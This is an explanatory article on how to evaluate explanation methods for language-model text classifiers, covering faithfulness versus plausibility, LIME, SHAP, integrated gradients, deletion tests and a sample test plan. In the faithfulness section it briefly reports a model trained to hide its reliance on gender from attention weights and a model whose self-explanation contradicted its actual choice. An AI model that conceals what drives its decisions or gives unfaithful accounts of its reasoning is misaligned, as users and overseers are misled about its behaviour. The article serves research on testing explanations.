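# Evaluating explanations of language-model classifiers against established explainability methods

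## Language-model classifiers and the explanations given for them

A language-model classifier is a neural network that assigns a text a label from a fixed list. A restaurant chain might use one to sort reviews into "positive" and "negative", and a moderation team might use one to search posts for hate speech. Developers first train the network as a language model, using large amounts of text to teach it to predict missing words or the next word, and then adapt it to the labelling task.

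A modest network of this kind has about 150 million numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a text received its label. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built many methods that produce explanations, which are statements about what in the text or the network led to the label. Each explanation is a claim about one particular classifier, the explained model, and can be false. How closely anyone can check it depends first on what an outsider can observe of the explained model, which varies with how its developers built it.

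### Three ways of building a classifier

The classic design is the fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word, and each list reflects the whole text. *BERT* (2018) introduced the best-known encoder and describes how to make it into a classifier. A special marker goes in front of the text, and a small output layer takes the marker's list of numbers as input. Fine-tuning then trains all the parameters together on labelled examples. The output layer produces one score per label, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With a score of 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + e^0), or about 9.03 / 10.03 = 0.90. Anyone who has the model's files can see these probabilities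 to many decimal places, along with every intermediate number in the computation. An encoder does not write text, so it offers no explanation in words.

Developers can also fine-tune a generative model, the type behind chatbots, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compared two ways to do this on patent texts. One attaches a small output layer to the model's representation of the last token, much as in an encoder, and the other trains the model to write the label's name as its answer. On a five-class task, the best model with an output layer reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed and false labels) of 0.860. The best label-writing model reached 0.853, a difference that chance could easily explain, and an encoder specialised in patents reached 0.854.

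Accuracy therefore gives little reason to choose between the two versions on such a task, but they provide different information. The output layer gives a probability for every label directly. The label-writing version gives probabilities for tokens, and Yousefiramandi and Cooney had to restrict its output to the permitted labels. Adding an output layer requires access to the model's hidden representations, which is why *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) used one only with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. It can also make the model worse at writing. *CLSGen* (2026) found that training a generative model purely to classify damaged its ability to write text, so a developer with a good classifier and full access to its internals may still have no usable explanation in words.

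The remaining option, which requires no training, is to send a large general-purpose model the review with an instruction such as "answer positive or negative" and take the reply as the label. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), only two of the prompted models consistently did worse than a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, but the encoder beat most of them at identifying genres and topics. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, and found the encoders at least as accurate and far cheaper to run. Newer models have since replaced the prompted ones in both comparisons, so the accuracy results may be more out of date than the cost results.

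A prompted model that runs on a company's servers exposes the least information. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) shows developers how to request the log probability of each output token (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it) and up to five likely tokens for each position. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request for log probabilities unless they switch off the model's reasoning. They can do this with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers who reach Claude models through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

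A researcher who sees only a model's text output can still estimate the probability of a label by sending the same review many times and counting the answers. If 90 of 100 replies are "positive", the estimate is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03. An edit to the review that changes the true probability by 0.02 is too small to detect through that noise, but it would be visible with an encoder, which outputs the probability directly.

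### Five explanations of one review

Suppose the model being explained receives the restaurant review "The food was excellent but the service was slow" and assigns "positive" a probability of 0.90. An attribution scores each word's contribution to that prediction. The scores might be +0.50 for "excellent", −0.15 for "slow", and near zero for the rest. A counterfactual explanation is a small edit that changes the prediction. Replacing "excellent" with "average" might lower the probability of "positive" to 0.30, changing the label to "negative".

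Concept explanations use properties of the text that people can name, here "praises the food" and "complains about the service". The explanation would be that the praise raised the probability more than the complaint lowered it. A self-explanation is text that a language model writes about its own prediction, such as "The review is positive because the customer's praise for the food outweighs the slow service." A description of internal activations concerns the numbers that the network computes between input and output. An example might be that a pattern in these numbers that usually appears when a text praises food is strong at the word "excellent".

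The five are consistent with one another, but each would be checked differently. If the attribution is right, deleting "excellent" should lower the probability sharply. The counterfactual can be checked by running the classifier once on the edited review. The self-explanation contains no quantities, so someone has to work out what would count as evidence against it. The presence of the pattern in the activations does not show that the network used it to choose the label. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, cites an experiment in which language models encoded the tense and number of words even though neither was relevant to the task.

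The explanations available for a classifier depend on how much access a researcher has to it. Descriptions of activations and attributions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, require access to the model's internals. Counterfactuals and attributions computed by deleting words require only inputs and outputs. For a prompted model on a company's servers, researchers are mostly limited to these two methods and self-explanations.

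### Built-in explanations, and explanations of a whole model

Most explanation methods are post-hoc, meaning they are applied after the classifier has been trained. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that these methods leave the classifier unchanged, but that the resulting explanation may not reflect the actual basis for the prediction. The alternative is to design the classifier so that the explanation is part of the computation. The leading example is the concept bottleneck model, which Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe as two functions in sequence. The first maps the input to scores for named concepts, and the second predicts the label using only those scores. For the restaurant review, the scores might be 0.95 for "praises the food" and 0.90 for "complains about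 the service".

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that somebody has to verify the claim that a model is interpretable by design. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each word as it processes the others. Researchers had treated these as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on them. A concept bottleneck model is open to similar doubts. If its "praises the food" score also rises with the length of the review, the label depends partly on length, which the concept's name does not show.

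Self-explanations fit neither group well. The model being explained writes them itself, but when it writes the label before the reasons, the label cannot have depended on the written reasons.

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the claim that "excellent" contributed +0.50 in this review. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, such as the claim that the classifier gives food more weight than service across all reviews. A local claim does not establish a global one, because a word's effect can change from one review to another. "Slow" lowers the probability of "positive" here but might raise it in a review that praises slow-cooked lamb. Even a thousand local explanations support a global claim only if they come from reviews similar to those the claim covers.

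### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what determines the model's prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Researchers had often confused the two. Lyu and colleagues use two extremes to show that either can occur without the other. A complete copy of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince no one. A list of the words people say they would rely on themselves, presented as the model's explanation, would be perfectly plausible but contain no information about the model.

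Almost any reader of the restaurant review above will accept "excellent" as the reason for "positive". But the classifier might have learned to rely on "food" because that word happened to appear mostly in positive training reviews. The review would then still score 0.88 without "excellent" but only 0.45 without "food", and an explanation that names "excellent" would be plausible but wrong. This example is invented, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that large language models may keep predicting a sentiment even after researchers remove every word that expresses one.

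Such errors do most harm when people act on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Pruthi and colleagues (2020), as reported by Lyu and colleagues, trained a model to put minimal attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still relying on gender for its predictions. A user who inspected the attention weights would have seen no sign of the bias.

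An explanation can help its users and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with these highlights because highlighted punctuation looks odd and would signal an error, yet none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its decision.

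The gap is especially hard to see in self-explanations, since the text is fluent whether or not it is true. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined the edits that models proposed as sufficient to change their own decisions. Larger models did better at this. Prompts that guided the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to human reasons but less faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision.

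*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also provides evidence in favour of self-explanations. Those from every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. In one case, however, a model explained its decision in a dilemma about pedestrians, then went against that explanation and chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Self-explanations are therefore informative on average, but a reader who has only one cannot tell whether it is faithful.

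### Why nobody can annotate the true explanation

A label is easy to test because people can read the review, agree that it is positive, and record that as the correct answer. Explanations have no comparable correct answer. Annotators can mark the words that justify "positive" to them, and some datasets include such markings, but these show how people would decide, not how the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot provide a correct answer for explanations at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also argue against using correct labels in the evaluation, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and judging an explanation by what the model should have done measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

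Suppose two classifiers both assign the restaurant review a probability of 0.90, but one relies on "excellent" and the other on "food". If an annotator marks "excellent" as the important word, that answer is wrong for the second classifier. Attributions that look odd are also hard to judge. Lyu and colleagues point out that if an attribution gives the most weight to words such as "the" and "a", it may be unfaithful, or the classifier may really rely on those words because of some accident in its training data. Inspecting the attribution more closely will not show which is the case.

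Full access to the parameters gives the exact computation, but it does not solve this problem either, because there is no agreed rule for deriving a reason from millions of multiplications. Lyu and colleagues also found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the field.

Researchers can measure the classifier's behavior. If they delete "excellent" and run both models again, the probability of "positive" might fall from 0.90 to 0.40 in one and from 0.90 to 0.88 in the other. This measurement can serve as a reference answer for scoring an explanation, and it distinguishes the two models, which the annotator could not do. But it is still a substitute and relies on its own assumptions. Deleting the word leaves "The food was but the service was slow", and the broken grammar may cause part of the fall. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that removing even a comma can change a language model's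 output. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would be faithful on every input, and asked researchers to report degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks and kinds of text.

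## Setting up a fair comparison

People who propose a new explanation method usually claim that it explains a classifier better than existing methods do. Testing that claim requires choosing a classifier, a set of texts and a definition of "better". These choices can determine which method wins, so it is best to write them down before running any experiments.

### Writing a claim that could be false

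The claim "This method explains the review classifier faithfully" is too vague to test. A testable version would be "On English restaurant reviews of up to 100 words, deleting the three words that the method ranks highest lowers the probability of the predicted label more than deleting the three that LIME ranks highest." LIME is an established attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many variations of one text. A positive result would not show that the same holds for film reviews or other classifiers.

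It should also be clear whether the claim is local or global, because the two need different evidence. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concept explanations, tests local explanations against a concept's effect on one text, and global explanations against its average effect over many texts. Suppose mentioning a low price raises the probability of "positive" by 0.30 in half of all reviews and lowers it by 0.30 in the other half. An explanation that gives price an effect of zero is then correct globally but wrong about every review.

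The right measure of success depends on who will use the explanation. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) list users such as developers who want to debug a model, decision-makers who need to know when to trust it, and people who want to contest its decision, among others. They also warn that a common laboratory test, in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output, may not show whether the explanation helps with a real decision. For example, to test a claim that explanations help moderators catch more of the classifier's mistakes, researchers have to count the mistakes moderators catch.

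Choosing the measure in advance matters just as much. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) ran eight attribution methods on one sentiment classifier and one set of film reviews. DeepLIFT scored best overall on faithfulness, Integrated Gradients gave the simplest explanations, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the words, agreed best with human annotators. A team that chose its measure after seeing these results could have ranked any of the three first.

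### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on explanation use "baseline" to mean two things. One is a reference method, such as LIME, which is already established and produces a competing explanation. The other is a reference answer, a measurement of the explained model used to score both explanations, such as how much the model's predicted probability falls when the word "excellent" is deleted. LIME's score for "excellent" is not a reference answer, because it is another estimate and can be wrong.

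Researchers who treat agreement with an established method as evidence of faithfulness overlook that two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) reports how much the explanations from different methods overlap for the same abstracts, which helps show whether the choice of method matters but not whether the explanations are faithful. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) point out that any explanation method ranks first if explanations are scored by how close they are to its own. Scoring a new method by its agreement with SHAP puts SHAP first in this way, and the new method loses points wherever it improves on SHAP.

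The choice of reference answer can also change how explanation methods rank. Toker and colleagues measured how a classifier's output changed when one concept in a text changed, and scored eight methods against that measurement. Methods that search for a similar existing text with the changed concept did better than asking a language model to edit the original. Earlier work on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews edited by people, had found the reverse. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which gave them an advantage when human edits were the reference answer. But their texts were also much longer than CEBaB's and were written by a language model, so the reference answer may not be the only cause.

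### Matching the method to the question

A fair reference method answers the same question as the new one. *Questioning the AI* (2020) sorted explanation methods by the user questions they can answer, and separated "why this prediction?" from "how to be that?", which asks what change would produce a different prediction. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) turned this into a guide for choosing a method to suit each question, which it offers only as a suggestion. The table below applies the same idea to text classifiers and adds a test for each question.

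| Question | Suitable reference methods | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Which words mattered? | LIME, SHAP, deleting one word at a time | Remove the highest-ranked words and measure the change in probability |
| What would change the label? | An established generator of counterfactual edits | Run the classifier on each edit, then record whether the label changes and how large the edit is |
| Which concepts mattered? | Matching with similar texts, edits by a language model, a concept bottleneck model | Compare the stated effect with the measured effect of changing that concept |
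| What will it do on similar inputs? | No explanation at all, then any of the explanations above | Ask an observer to predict the classifier's outputs on new texts, with and without the explanation |

A comparison is meaningless if the test doesn't match the question an explanation answers. The counterfactual explanation of the restaurant review replaces only "excellent". A test that deletes each method's top three words would penalise it for naming only one, even though replacing that word was enough to change the label. An attribution would do just as badly on a test of which edit changes the label, because it doesn't provide a replacement for "excellent".

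### What to hold equal

First, every method should explain the same model. A common deletion score, comprehensiveness, removes words from the most to the least important and averages the fall in the model's output over all the steps. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses two small models to show why nobody should compare this score across models. Each model adds up four inputs, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. With every input set to 1, both output 1.0, and the weights are the exact attributions. The first model's output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75, and the second's by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores 0.15 higher because its model relies on fewer inputs.

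The same happens with real classifiers. Edin and colleagues found that the highest score any word order could reach on short reviews was typically about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. They recommend rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. Rescaling often changed the ranking of models but rarely changed the ranking of methods within one model, so it is usually unnecessary when comparing methods on a single classifier.

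The methods also have to be compared on the same inputs, including the difficult ones. Suppose a new method returns an explanation for only 300 of 500 reviews, mostly short, easier ones, and its inventors average over those 300. Its average will beat that of a reference method that attempted all 500, even if the two do equally well on the short reviews. Choosing the texts early helps. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026), which concerns tabular data rather than text, chose its ten test datasets before tuning the method and used the same cases in every comparison.

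Access is harder to equalise because it takes several forms. A method with access to probabilities can distinguish a deletion that lowers "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60 from one that lowers it only to 0.88. The label stays "positive" in both cases, so a method with access only to labels can't distinguish them. A method that uses the network's internal activations should outperform one that uses only the text and the label; otherwise the extra access has gained nothing. Extra training data is another form of access, and it was also unequal in the published comparison of CB-LLM, a language model with a built-in concept bottleneck.

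Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, show how much such data can matter. They trained copies of sentiment classifiers to predict how the original's output would change if one concept in a restaurant review changed. For a BERT classifier, the best earlier method that used no pairs of reviews differing in one concept had an average error of 0.74. The new method's error was 0.63 when it learned from pairs of existing reviews and 0.45 when it learned from reviews that people had edited. Anyone comparing only 0.45 with 0.74 would therefore credit the method with an improvement that came largely from the human edits. Wu and colleagues also gave the same edits to an older method, but its error fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The edits helped only the method designed to use them, which the unequal comparison could not have shown.

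Letting only one method query the classifier again can give it an even larger misleading advantage. Suppose each edit from two counterfactual generators has a 40% chance of changing the label. One generator submits its first edit. The other writes up to five, tests each on the classifier and submits the first that works. If the attempts are independent, the second generator succeeds 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of the time, compared with 40% for the first.

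The number of queries matters even when every method is allowed to query the model. *CUBE* (2025) compared six ways of estimating how pairs of features interact in tabular data, and gave each the same number of queries. One of them, Faith-Banzhaf-2, had large errors with few queries but the smallest average error at the largest number tested on each dataset. Testing only one number of queries would have hidden this change, so it is better to report results for at least two. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* gave LIME and SHAP 1,000 variations of each text. A new method with 1,000 queries might beat a version of SHAP restricted to 64 only because 64 queries were too few for SHAP's scores to stabilize.

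Longer explanations also have an advantage, because deleting six words usually lowers the probability more than deleting three, even if the extra three are arbitrary. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found a less obvious version of this problem in image models. To score a concept explanation, researchers need a rule that turns it back into a prediction. Two earlier evaluations used complicated rules that first rebuilt the model's internal numbers from the concept scores. Neither rule used the importance that the explanation gave to each concept, so getting every importance wrong would not lower an explanation's score. When Kumar and Ahuja used a simple weighted sum instead, several methods that had seemed faithful no longer did. The rule should therefore use little beyond what the explanation shows the reader.

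Unequal tuning can bias a comparison and is easy to overlook. Suppose a team tries 20 settings of its own method on the test texts and runs LIME once with its default settings. If all 20 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will on average be about 0.037 above the true value. The team can avoid this bias by trying the same number of settings for every method, on texts not used in the final test.

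Zhou and Shah used an extreme form of tuning, searching directly for the ranking of words that did best on the scoring measure. On one sentiment classifier, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP and 0.218 for random scores. It could take tens of thousands of model runs per sentence. They see little reason not to optimise a measure if it really represents quality, and their explanations also did well on average on measures that the search had not targeted. But a method that has optimised one measure should also be compared on another.

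### Comparing built-in with post-hoc explanations

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) do not meet the first of these conditions. A CBM's explanation is about the CBM itself, while LIME or SHAP would explain the ordinary black-box classifier that the CBM is meant to replace. No adjustment to the scoring fully removes this problem, so researchers have to decide which narrower question they want answered.

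The most practical option is to compare whole systems. A restaurant chain might find that an encoder with SHAP labels 470 of 500 reviews correctly and a CBM labels 450 correctly, but that analysts predict the CBM's behaviour better from its explanations. The chain can then decide whether the clearer explanations are worth 20 more errors. Liao and Varshney note, however, that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, especially on well-structured data with meaningful features. The chain can use this comparison to choose which system to deploy, but not to conclude that concept scores would explain the encoder better than SHAP does, because the CBM may simply be easier to explain.

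Researchers who want to explain the black-box encoder can train a CBM to imitate it, using the encoder's outputs as targets instead of the true labels. Wu and colleagues tested one such method, the S-Learner. A BERT model first estimates the concepts in a review, such as positive food and negative service, and a logistic regression then learns to reproduce the black box's output from those estimates. To predict the effect of better service, the researchers change only the service value and recompute the regression's output.

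The explanation applies to the encoder only to the extent that the CBM imitates it successfully, so the agreement between the two has to be reported. If they give the same label to 460 of 500 reviews, agreement is 92%, and for the other 40 the CBM explains a decision that the encoder did not make. Some of that agreement may be due to chance. If both models call 80% of reviews positive, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% even if their labels were otherwise unrelated. The models can also agree for different reasons. If good food and good service usually occur together, a CBM that relies on service can imitate an encoder that relies on food, and the difference will appear only on reviews where one is good and the other is bad. Agreement on reviews edited to separate the two should therefore be reported separately.

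The concept scores can also be wrong, particularly when another model supplied the concept labels for training. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studied bottlenecks added to an existing network and concluded that labelling errors make them unfaithful only if the errors are systematically related to the network's features. Random mistakes in labelling reviews as "complains about service" would largely cancel out. But if the labeller wrongly marks long reviews as complaints and the network encodes length, the concept score will partly measure length.

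Another option is to score each explanation against its own model, comparing the CBM's with the CBM's measured behaviour and SHAP's with the encoder's. This shows how accurately each explanation describes its model, but not which method is better, because the error also depends on the model being explained. For example, a classifier that labels every review "positive" is useless but has a perfect explanation. In Wu and colleagues' study, one version of their proxy for an LSTM, an older type of network, had an error of 0.54 when it explained the original classifier and 0.42 when it explained itself. The explanation method was the same, and the two models were almost equally accurate at sentiment (F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.59).

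Researchers can also apply the post-hoc methods to the interpretable model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* did this for one version of its model. The researchers ranked the features behind the same predictions using LIME, SHAP and the built-in explanation, then removed up to ten features in each order and recorded the fall in probability. Because all three methods explain the same model, this comparison shows whether the built-in explanation adds anything to what LIME could have found. With a CBM, the post-hoc methods should attribute predictions to concepts rather than words, so that both explanations measure the importance of the same features. The result applies only to the interpretable model, not to the black box.

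### A test plan for 500 reviews

Suppose the restaurant chain has a fine-tuned encoder that labels reviews "positive" or "negative", and a researcher has invented a new attribution method for it. The plan below is one way to test the method.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new method's top three words lower the probability of the predicted label by at least 0.03 more, on average, than those of LIME or SHAP |
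| Scope | Local explanations of this encoder, on English restaurant reviews of 5 to 100 words |
| User | An analyst looking for words that the classifier should not rely on |
| Test texts | 500 random reviews that played no part in training or tuning; a method that returns nothing for a review scores zero on it |
| Reference answer | The measured fall in probability after deleting the three words |
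| Reference methods | LIME and SHAP |
| Access | Texts in and probabilities out, with no true labels and no internals |
| Queries | 1,000 per review for each method, then a second run with 100 |
| Length | Exactly three words |
| Tuning | 20 settings for each method, on 200 other reviews |
| Checks | Three random words as a control, and a statistical test on the paired differences |
| Built-in alternative | A CBM trained on the same labelled reviews; report its accuracy separately and leave it out of the deletion ranking |

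The main run needs 500 × 3 × 1,000 = 1.5 million queries, which is manageable for a small encoder but could be expensive for a prompted model billed per request. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.20 across reviews, the average difference has a standard error of 0.20 / √500, or about 0.009. That is precise enough to distinguish an advantage of 0.06 from the required 0.03.

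Suppose the average fall with 1,000 queries is 0.48 for the new method, 0.41 for LIME and 0.42 for SHAP, and with 100 queries it is 0.33, 0.36 and 0.35 respectively. The claim that the new method does better than LIME and SHAP then holds only with 1,000 queries. An analyst who can run only 100 queries per review should use LIME or SHAP.

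## Word-attribution methods and deletion tests

LIME and SHAP are the most common baselines for new word-attribution methods, and researchers with access to a network's internals usually add integrated gradients. The three define a word's "contribution" differently, so they can give different results for the same review even when each calculation is correct.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier using only its inputs and outputs. LIME makes many damaged copies of a text by deleting words at random. From the restaurant review it might produce "The food was but the service was slow" and "food excellent slow". It runs the classifier on every copy, records the probability of "positive", and fits a simple formula that predicts those probabilities from the words present:

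g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ becomes the word's score. To keep the explanation short, LIME limits how many words can have a score. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues multiply the squared error on each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the cosine distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a width the user sets.

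The width strongly affects how much each copy counts. For a text of nine different words, a copy that keeps only two of them has a distance of 0.53. Its weight is 0.61 if the width is 0.75 but only 0.01 if the width is 0.25, so with the wider setting, badly damaged copies influence an explanation that should be local. The copies are also random, so a second run can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. A formula that adds up scores for separate words also cannot represent "not bad", where the meaning depends on the pair. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this limit and suggested checking how well the formula fits the copies.

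LIME can still expose serious faults that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value from game theory, with the words as the players and the classifier's output as the payout that they share. If v(S) is the output when only the words in the set S are present, the score of word i in a text of n words is

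φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. This is the same as adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when word i arrives.

To show the calculation with two words, suppose the other seven words of the review stay in place, and the probability of "positive" is 0.90 with both "excellent" and "slow", 0.40 without "excellent", 0.96 without "slow" and 0.50 without either. If "excellent" is added first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.96, and if it is added second, from 0.40 to 0.90. Its score is the average of 0.46 and 0.50, or +0.48. The same steps give "slow" a score of −0.08. The two scores add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.90 and 0.50.

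That exact sum is one of four properties that make the Shapley value attractive. The other three are that words with identical effects get identical scores, a word with no effect gets a score of zero, and a word's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for each model. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes that no other attribution method has all four.

The exact calculation is rarely possible. Nine words have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, which a small encoder can process quickly, but 50 words have about 10¹⁵. Practical versions therefore estimate the scores from a sample of subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the original version, Kernel SHAP, which combines LIME's linear fit with Shapley values and assumes that the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

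### Integrated gradients

A gradient reflects only tiny changes in the input, which can be misleading if the output has levelled off. Suppose a score rises in step with some feature until both reach 1 and then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) solved this with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral input, the baseline x′, to the real input x:

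IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full score.

A computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at separate points along the path. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points bring the result within 5%. For text, the path runs through the lists of numbers that represent the words, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its list. The points in between do not correspond to actual words.

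As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects every score. If a baseline of padding tokens gets 0.55 for "positive", the scores for the restaurant review add up to 0.35, but if a baseline of zeros gets 0.30, they add up to 0.60. There is no agreed way to choose a baseline. The original claim that integrated gradients are the only method with certain desirable properties also has counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the claim with different sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfy within a particular class of methods.

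### Access and cost with a large model

Integrated gradients need access to the model's parameters, so they can't be used on closed commercial models. They also need a lot of memory, which is why *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) left them out for models with seven billion parameters or more. But *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) ran a version with 25 points on a model with eight billion parameters, so the size limit depends on the equipment and the settings.

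LIME and SHAP require a lot of computation mainly because they run the model many times for each explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input per explanation with a random forest, which took under three seconds on a laptop. A large language model would take far longer, and Admoni and colleagues used only 500 copies. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a version of SHAP designed to use fewer runs needs T × (M + 1) × B runs per case, where T is the number of random orders, M the number of features and B the number of background examples that supply values for missing features. With 4 orders, 21 features and 5 examples, this version needs 440 runs per case, compared with about 2,205 for Kernel SHAP. At 440 runs each, 250 cases take 110,000 runs.

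These figures assume that each run returns a probability. If a provider returns only text, estimating each probability from 100 replies raises the total to 44,000 requests per case. AlMarri and colleagues avoided this by asking the model to write its probability as a number. SHAP then explains the written number, which may not match how often the model would choose that label.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

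DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label. Agreement with those markings measures plausibility. For faithfulness they proposed two other measures, which compare the model's output before and after an edit. If m(x) is the probability of the predicted label for the text x, and r is the set of words that the explanation selects, then

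comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model needed the selected words. Low sufficiency means that those words were nearly enough by themselves.

Suppose an attribution ranks "excellent" and "food" highest in the restaurant review. Deleting both lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. Keeping only "food excellent" gives a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both are good scores. However, deleting two random words lowers the probability by 0.15 on average, so only 0.35 of the 0.50 reflects the choice of words. Without this random control, a reader might credit the explanation with the full 0.50.

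It is also impossible to tell from the scores whether both words mattered. If deleting "excellent" alone lowers the probability to 0.40, "food" added nothing, but the two-word explanation still has a comprehensiveness of 0.50. Comparing explanations of equal length doesn't solve this, because they may contain different numbers of words that don't affect the prediction.

The two measures can legitimately disagree. In "The food was excellent and the staff were superb", deleting "excellent" may lower the probability by only 0.02, since "superb" remains. An explanation consisting only of "excellent" then has poor comprehensiveness but may have very good sufficiency, because "excellent" is one real reason for the prediction but not the only one. DeYoung and colleagues offered the measures as a starting point and did not claim they were the best available.

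### The problem of unnatural texts

The main objection to these tests is that deletion creates texts unlike any in the training data. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". The classifier wasn't trained on such input, so its output may reflect the broken sentence more than the missing words. LIME and most text versions of SHAP compute their scores from similarly broken text. They may therefore do better in deletion tests because they were fitted to the classifier's outputs on such text, which may differ from its outputs on real reviews.

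The fall in probability shows how the classifier responds to deletion, but an analyst usually wants to know what it does with reviews that customers might write. Comparing this fall with the fall after random deletions helps more, because random deletions also break the text and their effect can be subtracted. This works only if both kinds of deletion do similar damage. Random choices often remove words such as "the", and losing "the" may harm a sentence less than losing its only adjective.

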